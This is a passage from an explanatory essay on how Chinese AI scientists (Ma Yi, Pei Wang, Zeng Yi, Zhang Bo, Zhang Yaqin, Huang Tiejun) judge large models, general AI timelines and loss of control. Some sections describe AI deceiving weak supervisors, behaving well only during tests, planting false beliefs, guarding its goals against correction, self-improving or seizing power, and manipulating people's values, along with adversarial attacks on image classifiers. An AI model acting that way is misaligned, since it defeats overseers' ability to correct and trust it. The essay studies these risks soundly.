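Ma is also tentative about what large models are missing. He distinguishes four stages of intelligence, in which evolution stores knowledge in DNA, animals store it in their brains, societies store it in language, and science goes beyond experience through abstraction. For example, a child who has counted to 500 eventually realises that the numbers never end, although nobody has observed an infinite series. Ma suspects that this kind of abstraction takes more than compression, but he doesn't know what else it takes. He compares the problem to the one Alan Turing faced when people sensed that some things were not computable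 but had no definition of "computable". Until someone similarly defines understanding, Ma says, nobody can state conclusively that large models lack it.

### How Ma measures compression

In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency*, a lecture at the University of Illinois, Ma bases his theory on two principles. A system should learn the simplest structure that accounts for its data (parsimony), and it should learn by checking that its memory can recreate what it observed (self-consistency).

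Parsimony needs a measure of simplicity, and the obvious ones, entropy and volume, don't work. In the interview, Ma imagines eight dots on a line, either evenly spaced or in clusters. If each dot has a probability of one eighth, their Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, is three bits however they are arranged. Volume doesn't help either, because the dots and the line through them both have zero volume. Ma's solution is to allow a small error by treating each dot as a little ball. Neighbouring balls merge, and at some point describing a line takes less information than listing the dots.

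The coding rate makes this precise. It estimates how many bits per data point a system needs in order to store the data within a chosen error:

R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ )

Z is a table in which each of the n columns lists the d numbers that represent one data point. ε (epsilon) is the permitted error. Zᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and the product ZZᵀ measures how far the data spread in each direction. The determinant, det, turns that spread into a single volume. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It ensures that directions in which the data do not spread require no bits.

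A good memory also has to keep different things apart. Ma therefore compares the rate for all the data with the average rate for each group stored separately:

ΔR = R(Z, ε) − Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) R(Zⱼ, ε)

Here Zⱼ holds the nⱼ points in group j. The difference, called the rate reduction, is large when the groups lie far apart and each is compact.

Suppose a network represents each of four pictures, two of cats and two of dogs, by two numbers, with ε = 0.5. If it puts all four at the point (1, 0), ZZᵀ has 4 and 0 on its diagonal. Multiplying by d/nε², which is 2, and adding the identity matrix gives a matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Its determinant is 9, so the rate is ½ log₂ 9, or about 1.58 bits per picture. The same calculation for the cats alone, or the dogs alone, also gives 1.58, so the rate reduction is zero, as it should be when the network represents cats and dogs identically.

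Now suppose the network moves the dogs to (0, 1). The diagonal of ZZᵀ becomes 2 and 2, the determinant rises to 25, and the rate for all four pictures is about 2.32 bits. Each group still needs only 1.58, so the rate reduction is 0.74. A network that maximises it will learn to separate the animals. (The formula leaves out the cost of recording which group a picture belongs to.)

Ma does not want the shortest possible code, which nobody can compute in general. He points out that it would look like a string of random digits, whereas a brain has to organise its memories so that it can find them again.

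### From the formula to CRATE

Researchers design most networks by trial and error. Ma compares this to natural selection, because many groups try things without a guiding principle and the lucky designs survive. His group instead derives the layers of its CRATE (Coding Rate Reduction Transformer) networks from the rate reduction.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets tokens exchange information, and a second step that transforms each token separately. CRATE is designed to maximise the rate reduction minus a penalty for using too many non-zero numbers. It assumes that the tokens should settle near a set of simple, flat structures called subspaces. Its first step approximates the small change to the tokens that would most reduce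 the bits needed to store them there. This step has almost the same form as attention, but it uses one learned matrix per subspace where an ordinary transformer uses three. The second step rewrites each token with as few entries as possible from a learned dictionary of patterns. A layer performs both steps once, and a deep network repeats them.

CRATE is interpretable in the sense that its designers know what each layer is for. But its subspaces and dictionary come from training, and somebody still has to work out what the learned patterns stand for. A designer could know that a layer compresses its input without knowing whether the network has learned to deceive people.

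The derivation also makes Ma's position on large models less hostile than it first appears. If attention is a step in compression, and compression is how animals learn, then the transformer is a reasonable part of an intelligent system. He still objects that large models apply it to text, do not keep correcting themselves, and may be unable to reach abstraction.

### Does further training only add memorised material?

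Ma helped test whether training after the first stage gives a model anything more than new material to memorise. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates correct answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). The experiments used an open 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that accepts text and images.

In one task, a card game, the model saw four cards and had to combine their values, using each once, to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule each time, so a model that had learned arithmetic could adapt, while one that had memorised solutions would give wrong answers. In the other task, following directions through city streets, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had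 to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Two further tests kept the rules but changed what the model saw, from black suits to red and from New York to other cities.

Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same starting model, which had already had some fine-tuning, and the same amount of computation in the tests of new rules. The scores under the unfamiliar conditions were as follows, in per cent:

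| Change between training and test | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
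| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

For the new direction words, the scores count single steps, so they do not show how often the model reached its destination.

Fine-tuning made the model worse in every row, and reinforcement learning made it better. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 is especially informative, because the model handled relative directions well before it was trained on compass ones. The reinforcement learning result for other cities also beat the benchmark's previous best score of 44 per cent, set by a more elaborate system built on a proprietary model.

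This counts against the idea that training can only add memorised material. But the changes were small variations on tasks the model had practised, and it still failed most of the card problems under the new values. Reinforcement learning also depended on fine-tuning. Without any, the model rambled so much that it could not earn useful rewards, and after too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not undo the damage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can match or surpass reinforcement learning in some cases, and proposes filtering the training data to narrow the remaining gap.

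In this set-up a checking program judges each answer, and the model can try again after seeing the verdict. Reinforcement learning improved the score under new card values by only 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt, but by 5.99 points when it had up to ten. So the model generalised best when it could compare its answers with a result and correct them, which is roughly the loop that Ma regards as intelligence. However, people wrote the checker, and Ma wants a system that can find its own mistakes.

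Eleven months after the experiment, he told Machine Learning Street Talk that developers use reinforcement learning to make models emulate how people solve mathematical problems. He still did not know whether the models understand why the logic has to hold or merely imitate the procedure. He also cited a test in which most leading models did worse than chance at simple spatial questions, but the test dates from 2024, and the models have changed a good deal since.

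None of this is a position on loss of control. The topics listed for the interview range from cybernetics to computer vision but do not include safety. HKU-CDS presents Ma's theory as a foundation for AI that is more interpretable and easier to verify, which would help people supervise a system. But researchers can want those qualities for purely scientific reasons, so this does not show whether Ma is worried about loss of control.

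### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang's views on safety are much better documented. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment "under insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system never knows everything relevant to its problem, never has time to consider everything it does know, and can face new problems at any moment. It should make the best use of the knowledge and resources it has. A system that escaped these limits would not be more intelligent in Wang's sense. He denies that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, is intelligent at all.

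His own design, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), applies this definition to logic. It can revise any of its beliefs. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence there is. If w is the number of relevant observations, confidence is w / (w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1. After one white swan, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency falls to 0.9 and the confidence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, because later observations could always contradict the belief. The system also ranks its tasks and beliefs by priority and devotes its limited time to those that seem most useful, so it can give a quick answer and improve it later.

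Large models fall short of this definition mainly because they stop learning. NARS has no separate training period and changes its beliefs as it works. A large model's weights are fixed after training and do not record how much evidence supports each belief in a form the model can update. A defender could reply that models adapt to instructions and examples within a conversation, and that reasoning models spend more time on harder problems. Wang's definition would count this as some intelligence, though temporary. It is also fair to ask what NARS has achieved, since a definition can identify a real weakness in large models without showing that NARS will overcome it at scale.

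The philosopher Xu Yingjin, of Fudan University in Shanghai, advocates NARS in China. His support for the system does not show what he thinks about loss of control, because a person can accept Wang's account of intelligence but reject his views on safety.

### Why Wang thinks nobody can design a safe general AI

In April 2012, Wang exchanged letters with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of general AI. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities. Wang agreed that, depending on what one means by general AI, it was likely this century and could threaten humanity's existence, but he rejected Muehlhauser's proposal.

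His main reason follows from his definition. An adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, which need not follow logically from the goals its designers gave it. Designers could control the result only by controlling all of the system's experience, which is impossible in practice. Wang concludes that a friendly AI will be the product of "proper education, not proper design". He compares the demand for a design that guarantees safety to requiring parents to have only babies who will never commit a crime. People would learn to educate such systems by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they could not work out how to make general AI safe before they knew how to build it.

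Wang thought that even good goals would not be enough to make a system safe. People rarely agree about what they want, so it is unclear whose wishes the system should follow, and a system with good goals can still do harm in a new situation it knows too little about. He therefore thought that guaranteed safety was impossible, although researchers should do their best to make systems safer. He also thought that nobody had the evidence to justify asking others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research.

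Muehlhauser answered with an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent may change its intermediate goals as it learns, but it has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Educating a system would then become difficult once it was capable enough to resist. Wang closed the exchange the next day without addressing this argument. The two men were partly discussing different kinds of machine. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that plans around stable final goals, and Wang had already said that he did not expect general AI to be like that.

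Muehlhauser also asked whether more research always makes people safer, and gave the example of making bird flu deadlier to humans in order to study it. Wang did not answer the comparison directly, which is a weakness in his case because his own premises seem to support caution. Building a general AI is riskier if nobody can guarantee its goals than if good design could guarantee them. A reader made a similar point in the comments, writing that Wang had given no argument against cutting funding for capabilities research. Another reader was less worried, reasoning that most badly educated children still grow up to be average people. Someone asked in response how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

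Wang wrote this years before ChatGPT, so it shows his view of general AI, not of large models. He did say that if a system's goals, knowledge and resources were all fixed, "we may get guaranteed safety", but it would be as unintelligent as an ordinary computer. A large model with frozen weights comes fairly close to that description, yet nobody can guarantee how it will behave, because its designers cannot foresee every input or trace what the network will do with it.

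## Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo: models that do not understand can still be dangerous

Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo agree with much of the criticism of large models, but they see a machine's lack of understanding as a reason to worry. A person who doesn't know why an action is wrong may do it by mistake and not notice the harm afterwards, and both men think today's AI is in roughly the same position. Zeng argues from philosophy and brain science, and Zhang from the mathematics of machine learning.

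### A machine without an "I"

Zeng builds brain-inspired AI, including networks whose artificial neurons send brief pulses as biological neurons do. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and an expert on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025).

In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng asks what people should do about machine intelligence that "Seems to be Intelligent but actually not, and may be Very Risky". He thinks behaviour can mislead, and contrasts this with the view, which he attributes to Alan Turing, that a machine is as intelligent as a human being if it behaves as intelligently as one.

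*对话曾毅* (Shen Qiusha, 2023), an interview with an accompanying article for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, includes one of Zeng's examples. If you tell a chatbot that you are unhappy and it asks how it could cheer you up, Zeng thinks it has only connected one piece of text with another, even though it seems to have understood your feelings. A large model has no concept of "I", he says, so it can't distinguish itself from other people and therefore can't put itself in their place, feel empathy or really understand an emotion.

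In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to morality, drawing on Wang Yangming, the Ming-dynasty thinker whom Zhu Songchun also draws on. They write that an AI system contains neither good nor evil before training, and that human data give it both. Developers then use human feedback to teach the system to know good from evil. But knowing, they argue, requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a sense of self, which the system lacks. They conclude that training large models on human feedback cannot produce "real moral AI".

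On this view, a model that refuses to help a poisoner has learned which answers people reward, not that killing is wrong, so it may behave badly when a request looks unlike those in its training.

Zeng and colleagues use Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to argue that engineers must give a machine a self before it can think, but Descartes's argument shows only that a thinker can be certain of its own existence. Someone who believes that models do reason can still accept the practical worry that rewarding approved answers does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations. However, a machine without moral understanding is not necessarily dangerous. Most lifts, for example, are safe although they do not understand death. Lack of moral understanding removes one possible safeguard, and the danger also depends on what a system can do and what people connect it to.

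### How a mere tool could threaten survival

Zeng makes his fullest case in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an article from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance that also ran in the Global Times. He describes two ways AI might endanger humanity's existence. In the long term, a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) might regard humans as ants and compete with them for resources. But he considers the short-term risk from tools like today's more urgent.

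He argues that because such a tool does not understand anything, it makes errors that people can't predict. If one of its operations threatened human survival, it would not realise this, since it doesn't know what humans, life and death are. People might not notice in time either.

Suppose an army uses AI to watch for nuclear attacks. The system mistakes sunlight on clouds for missile launches and recommends a counterstrike, and the officers have a few minutes to find the error. The system could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or generally intelligent, but only because people gave it a dangerous job. Zeng doesn't explain how a mere tool's error could endanger the whole species if people hadn't given it such a job.

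The other short-term risks he describes also depend on people. AI could worsen hostility and prejudice, criminals could misuse it, and armies could use it in autonomous weapons. He says that AI can "exploit human weaknesses". A system that understands nothing can do this because exploitation doesn't require a plan. For example, an algorithm that maximises viewing time may learn to recommend enraging videos because people keep watching them.

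Zeng took these arguments to the UN Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. He said that because the models have no real understanding, nobody can trust them as responsible agents, so they should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He called it "irresponsible" that chatbots use phrases like "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He wanted effective human control over all AI-enabled weapons and a human decision on any use of nuclear weapons. He also suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI.

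In the same speech he told the Council that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a different version, in which he also speaks of AI "replacing" humankind.) For the near term, he again pointed to systems that exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death is. He turned to AI takeover in the next sentence, saying that people have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind" and may need decades to find a solution.

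A tool doesn't need reasons, so by this point Zeng is talking about an agent that decides for itself. He sees near-term AI as dangerous because it understands too little, and superintelligence as dangerous because it would understand enough to make its own choices. He can therefore deny that large models are intelligent and still fear a takeover by some later system. But his evidence about large models, such as the chatbot's reply to an unhappy user, supports only the near-term danger.

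### What the Chinese signatories put their names to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause. People with very different views of large models could sign it. Its questions include whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. Its first note cites both Emily Bender's paper on "stochastic parrots" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

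Zeng signed, and the reasons he gave in the interview with Shen were mostly about the near term. Companies were rushing to build large models, but few had explained how they would prevent the risks. He thought the models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He also worried that false content would destroy trust, and that people were giving responsibility to tools that cannot bear it. He said six months would not be long enough to deal with all this, but would be much better than no preparation. He thought the challenge might be more urgent than climate change.

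A signature on the letter is weak evidence that a scientist fears takeover, because signatories had different worries. In the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, wants time to work out how students should use ChatGPT in their assignments. Another signatory, Cai, thinks people have only a couple of years to prepare and says nobody can "simply pray" that a smarter AI will feel compassion for them. Huang Tiejun also signed the letter.

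Zeng's team surveyed 566 people in China about the letter. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports that some opponents of a pause considered the fears meaningless because they thought large models were overrated, a conclusion Zeng rejects.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is better evidence of concern about the worst outcomes. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it, as did Zhang Yaqin, who thinks that large models won't become general AI by themselves. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names them and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua as the Chinese experts who supported the statement at its launch. Zhang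 Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute also signed. The statement doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so someone could sign it with either an accident or a takeover in mind. Zeng's article for the Global Times, published a few days after the statement, covers both.

### Red lines for machines and for people

Zeng has also signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. In his slides he distinguishes "AI redlines", which limit what systems may do, from "human redlines", which limit what people may do with them. He insists that people must not give up "meaningful and sufficient" control.

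Having a person formally in charge may not be enough. The slides mention someone who controlled three aircraft at once through a brain-computer interface, and put a question mark after the example. At the United Nations, Zeng warned that operators of AI weapons must not be given more information than they can handle. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations faster than he can check them is not in control of the machine. Zeng also asks whether human control could cause a catastrophe, since the people in charge may want to escalate a war.

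In the slides, he is clearest about takeover when he discusses AI that evolves by itself. Such a system might learn to use human limitations for its own purposes, change its goals, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing. On the same slide, he presents his laboratory's networks, which evolve their own circuits to solve problems better, as near-term progress. He doesn't suggest that these networks are dangerous. But his own field is trying to develop the self-evolution he fears in future AI, and this ability does not depend on scaling large models.

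### Teaching machines to care, and people to adapt

By 2025 Zeng's published work focused mainly on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI that is much smarter than people in line with human intentions. One existing idea is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In an experiment by other researchers, GPT-4 recovered much of its full ability after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor, and that a superintelligence might have no motive to remain a learner.

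They propose to combine external oversight with moral motives inside the system. The oversight would use automated tests to detect conflicts between the system's values and people's. Researchers would trace each conflict to its cause within the system and correct it, and humans would make the final decisions.

The inner part follows how Zeng and colleagues think morality evolved, with mammals first caring for their offspring and then extending this care to mates, relatives and larger groups. An AI system would start by perceiving its own body and learning to distinguish itself from others, then learn to infer what others think and share their feelings. Altruism and moral reasoning would develop from this. Zeng's slides include early experiments on these steps, including a robot that recognises itself in a mirror and a model of robot pain. Zeng and colleagues want developers to begin now,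 "like teaching a child", while AI is still controllable.

They use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, to explain why neither part is sufficient. An AI that has it can help people better, but it can also deceive them better. They cite research in which large models already induced false beliefs in other agents. This weakens Zeng's claim that current models are dangerous because they lack a self. A model that can plant a false belief without having a self already has some of the abilities that matter for takeover.

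Giving an AI a self might even make it more dangerous, because a system that understands what could harm it may try to protect itself from the people who supervise it. Empathy does not guarantee safety either, since people who love their families still hurt strangers. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees harmony with a superintelligence, and they keep external oversight partly because an empathetic system might resolve moral dilemmas in ways people would not want.

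The most unusual part of their proposal is that people should change as well. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They therefore want humans and AI to develop shared values together, which they call "co-alignment". This is hard to reconcile with human control. If a superintelligence manipulated people into adopting values that suited it, the result could look just like successful co-alignment. They do not explain how people could tell honest persuasion from manipulation by a mind much cleverer than ours, which their plan requires.

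Zeng has continued to work on governance with foreign researchers. According to Liu Chao Lab (2025), he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance in 2025.

### Zhang Bo's three generations of AI

Zhang Bo developed his criticism before ChatGPT existed. *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), which he wrote with Zhu Jun and Su Hang in 2020, divides the history of AI into generations. In the first, people wrote knowledge into machines as symbols and rules. The paper's example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Such systems reason in ways people can follow, but they cope badly with uncertainty and incomplete information. Second-generation systems learn from data with deep neural networks. They need far less expert knowledge, but they are fragile and opaque. Zhang, Zhu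 and Su want a third generation that combines knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

Their explanation of the fragility starts from how a network learns:

f* = arg min E[ l( f_θ(x), y ) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the correct answer. The network computes a function f_θ with parameters θ, and l is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training looks for the function f* with the lowest average penalty. In theory, f* approaches the true relation between inputs and answers as the data grow, but only if the choice of network and penalty does not depend on the data, the number of examples is practically unlimited, and the examples are complete and free of errors. Real data are never complete or free of errors, so a network can do very well on its training examples and still go badly wrong elsewhere.

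Zhang's team demonstrated this with a photograph of the Alps, which a network had identified correctly with 94.39 per cent confidence. The researchers calculated which tiny changes would most increase the network's error, and repeated the calculation ten times. The altered photograph looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99 per cent confidence. In another network, a unit that helped to recognise birds responded to a small detail of the head. It also responded to similar fragments in pictures of people, beer bottles and horses, and the network classified those pictures as birds.

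Zhang, Zhu and Su conclude that deep learning finds recurring fragments instead of meaningful parts such as a dog's legs, head and tail. This is why Zhang considers such systems hard to control. A tester can try a million photographs without finding the one on which the system fails, and an attacker can deliberately cause a failure.

Their main remedy is a system with two levels, in which symbolic knowledge guides the network from pixels towards objects and their parts. Knowing that dogs have legs and mountains do not should make the network less likely to mistake the Alps for a dog. But they say that building a usable store of common sense would be AI's "Manhattan Project", and that new attacks soon defeat many existing defences. In 2020, third-generation AI was still a research programme.

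These experiments used image classifiers, not large language models, but Zhang later found similar faults in ChatGPT. Xu Jinghui (2023) reports in *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革* that Zhang asked an early version for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. Zhang typed in the correct words, but it kept giving wrong answers when he asked again. He told the 2023 World AI Conference that ChatGPT inevitably makes errors, that a change in the prompt can completely change its answer, and that it does not detect its own errors.

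Even so, Zhang thought more highly of ChatGPT than Zeng did. He called it a step towards general AI because it could converse like a person and wasn't confined to one subject. He didn't consider it general, since it had succeeded only with language, but he thought understanding its inner workings would be the "golden key" to further progress. So his worry about control doesn't depend on large models being a dead end.

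### From unreliable machines to machines that surpass people

In November 2022, at a conference in Wuzhen, Zhang said that people used to expect a threat only from machines close to human intelligence. According to *Experts*, a China Daily report (Cui, 2022), he added that "we've started to lose control sooner than expected". Most of his examples were accidents and misuse. He mentioned biased or false output and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and recordings), and warned that systems under attack might act destructively.

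Logogram reports that he wanted laws and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision at every stage from research to use, and plans to repair the damage. At the time, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. These problems don't amount to an AI takeover, since an operator who can't predict what a system will do can usually still switch it off.

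But Zhang went further in the same speech, calling for measures to keep people from losing control of "potentially sentient robots" and warning that science fiction might otherwise come true. On other occasions he has said that people will lose control of machines whose intelligence surpasses theirs, and that AI with "subjective consciousness" (主观意识) could have catastrophic consequences. Logogram suggests that by this he means a system with long-term goals, an awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan strategically. This reading is sensible because a machine could have feelings and still be harmless.

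A network's mistaking the Alps for a dog does not suggest that it could seize power, so Zhang needs another argument to connect his worry about unreliable AI with his worry about losing control. The closest he comes is his claim that people can't make machines intelligent while keeping them completely obedient, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, developers will have to give up some control as they make AI more capable. Third-generation AI would only partly solve this problem. Better explanations could show people what a system was trying to do, but making a system with harmful goals more reliable would also make it better at pursuing them.

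Zhang also disagrees with Zeng about what to build. He has speculated that fully aligning large models with people would require giving them self-awareness, but he thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble ours. Zeng believes a machine without a self can never be moral. If Logogram has understood Zhang correctly, self-awareness alone would not make a machine dangerous, but together with long-term goals and the ability to plan, it could produce the kind of system he fears.

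## When these scientists expect general AI

Scientists who think large models are a dead end do not always put general AI far in the future. Zhu Songchun, the harshest critic of these models, presents a general agent as something his institute has already built. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin, who think large models can become part of general AI, give dates around the early 2040s. The dates mean little without each scientist's definition of general AI, and the definitions differ a great deal. The years in brackets are counted from the date of each statement.

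| Scientist | When he said it | Prediction | What counts as general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang | 2012 | Likely this century, depending on the definition | A system that adapts with too little knowledge and time |
| Huang Tiejun | 2015 | About 2045 | General AI built on analogue hardware |
| Huang Tiejun | 2024 | In 20 years (2044) | AI that perceives as people do, can do anything they can, and is far faster |
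| Zhang Yaqin | 2024 | In ten or even 20 years (2034–2044) | "True" general AI |
| Zhang Yaqin | June 2024 | In 15 to 20 years (2039–2044) | AI that passes a "new Turing test" in information, the physical world and biology |
| Zhu Songchun | 2024 onwards | The first general agent already exists | An agent with unlimited tasks, some of them self-generated, and its own values |
| Zeng Yi | February 2025 | Still far off | "True" general AI |

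Zhu's entry is a claim about an existing system more than a forecast. BIGAI's brochure of July 2026 describes Tongtong, the simulated child, as the world's first general agent and dates her release to 2024. Zhu can say this because his team treats generality as a matter of degree. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, divides general AI into five levels. An agent could therefore count as general at a low level, and this would not show when anyone will reach the top level. In the January 2025 interview that CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises, Zhu wants China to explore several paths at once, including models of human cognition and new algorithms. This is advice about research directions, and someone who follows it might still expect to succeed soon.

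Zeng's view is closer to what one would expect of a critic. China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025) reports him as saying that AI is advancing rapidly through data and computing power but is still far from general. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think safety can wait until general AI is near.

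### Zhang Yaqin's three stages

Zhang Yaqin has given the most detailed forecast. In a June 2024 essay, he divides progress towards general AI into three stages. AI should pass his "new Turing test" in understanding and producing language, images, sound and video within five years, in the physical world within ten, and in biology within 20. He includes brain-computer interfaces, drug development and links between large models and living bodies under biology. He doesn't set out general rules for the test, but he gives the example of a self-driving car, which would have to be at least ten times safer than a human driver and drive as smoothly as an experienced one.

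Zhang expects large models to dominate the industry for a decade and to lead to general AI, but not in their present form. He wants new algorithms, including world models (internal models of how the world behaves), and a hundredfold gain in efficiency. He thinks new technology may replace the transformer design of today's models within five years.

If he is right, the industry could have its new design by 2029 and still be 10 to 15 years from general AI. Most of the wait in his forecast seems to come from robots and biology, which his definition includes, rather than from the limits of large models. If general AI meant only the ability to do intellectual work on a computer, his forecast might imply that it could arrive around 2029.

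Zhang's more recent statements are about robots, and they fit his earlier schedule. In 2024 he predicted that robots would outnumber people within ten years. In March 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), he gave the date as about 2035. Ge (2026), in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, reports that Zhang expects a breakthrough in physical AI around 2031. That is within the ten years he allowed for the second stage, so two years of rapid progress in language models do not seem to have changed his mind about the physical world. He thinks household robots still face substantial hurdles because homes are complicated.

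### Zhang's dangers arrive before general AI

Zhang thinks AI could endanger people before the 2040s. In 2024 remarks published by his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he warned of three risks. First, large models can already imitate voices and faces, which could distort elections. Second, once they control things in the physical and biological world, they could do great harm if people lost control of them or criminals exploited them. He expected this risk to grow exponentially as banks, armies and decision-makers adopted the models. Third, he thought AI might pose a risk to human existence comparable to nuclear weapons or pandemics.

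The second of these dangers depends on what people connect AI to, so it can grow long before AI is general. Zhang was still making this point in June 2026, when he told Ge that a technical failure could be catastrophic if robots or groups of AI agents had access to financial networks, nuclear power stations or electricity grids.

His proposals are unusually strict for someone who also promotes the industry. He wants governments to require registration of AI systems above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and systems derived from them. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Registration would help governments enforce this, because they need to know where the copies are. He says regulators should get involved before engineers finish the technology, because by then it may be too late. He also wants companies,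 foundations and research institutes to spend at least 10 per cent of what they invest in large models on studying the risks, and every robot to have a person or company that is legally responsible for it.

In the June essay, Zhang gives two examples of red lines: an AI system must not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and it must not improperly increase its own power. Yet he also describes agents that write code and achieve a high degree of self-improvement as one of the main directions in which large models are developing. The two statements are compatible if people approve each improvement, but approval would mean little if the agents worked faster than people could check their work. By Zhang's own account, the industry is moving towards one of his red lines well before it reaches general AI.

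### Huang Tiejun's superbrain

According to Logogram, Huang wrote an article in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, about a "superbrain", a machine that matches or exceeds the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one, either by imitating the brain in hardware or by simulating it. He argued that machines could reproduce what the brain does, learn from ever more data and use components better than neurons. They could also run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly.

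He predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. By then large models could beat most people at competition mathematics, but scientists still disagreed about whether machines could surpass people at everything.

Repeated self-improvement is also a common reason to fear loss of control, since a system that keeps redesigning itself may change faster than its operators can follow. But Huang was mostly hopeful. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and might help them overcome their physical limits. He admitted he might be too optimistic, and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

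His predicted date barely moved between 2015, when he forecast a wait of 30 years, and 2024, when he forecast 20. ChatGPT may have made little difference because his first forecast was about analogue hardware, which computes with continuously varying signals. Better text models are weak evidence about when engineers will build that hardware. His 2024 definition also requires a machine that can do anything a person can, orders of magnitude faster, so AI could take over most office work in 2030 without meeting it.

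The American futurist Ray Kurzweil also predicted, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence in 2045. Huang's date therefore put him among the enthusiasts in 2015.

### Preparing for a danger decades away

In 2021, when general AI was still more than 20 years away by his estimate, Huang helped write *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper traces the danger to three sources: people may not be able to interpret the model, the algorithms or hardware may be unreliable, and the system may develop an "autonomous consciousness" that nobody can control.

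They propose to assess a system's ability, motivation and behaviour. Motivation matters as well as behaviour because a system might behave well only during tests. A system motivated to do harm but unable to do it is a smaller problem, though an upgrade could make it a larger one.

Liu and colleagues recommend different defences for different stages. During research, developers should check the theory, make their models interpretable, set strict limits on a system's basic values and agree on technical standards. When people begin to use the system, developers should prevent human misuse and mistakes, select its motives and give it human values.

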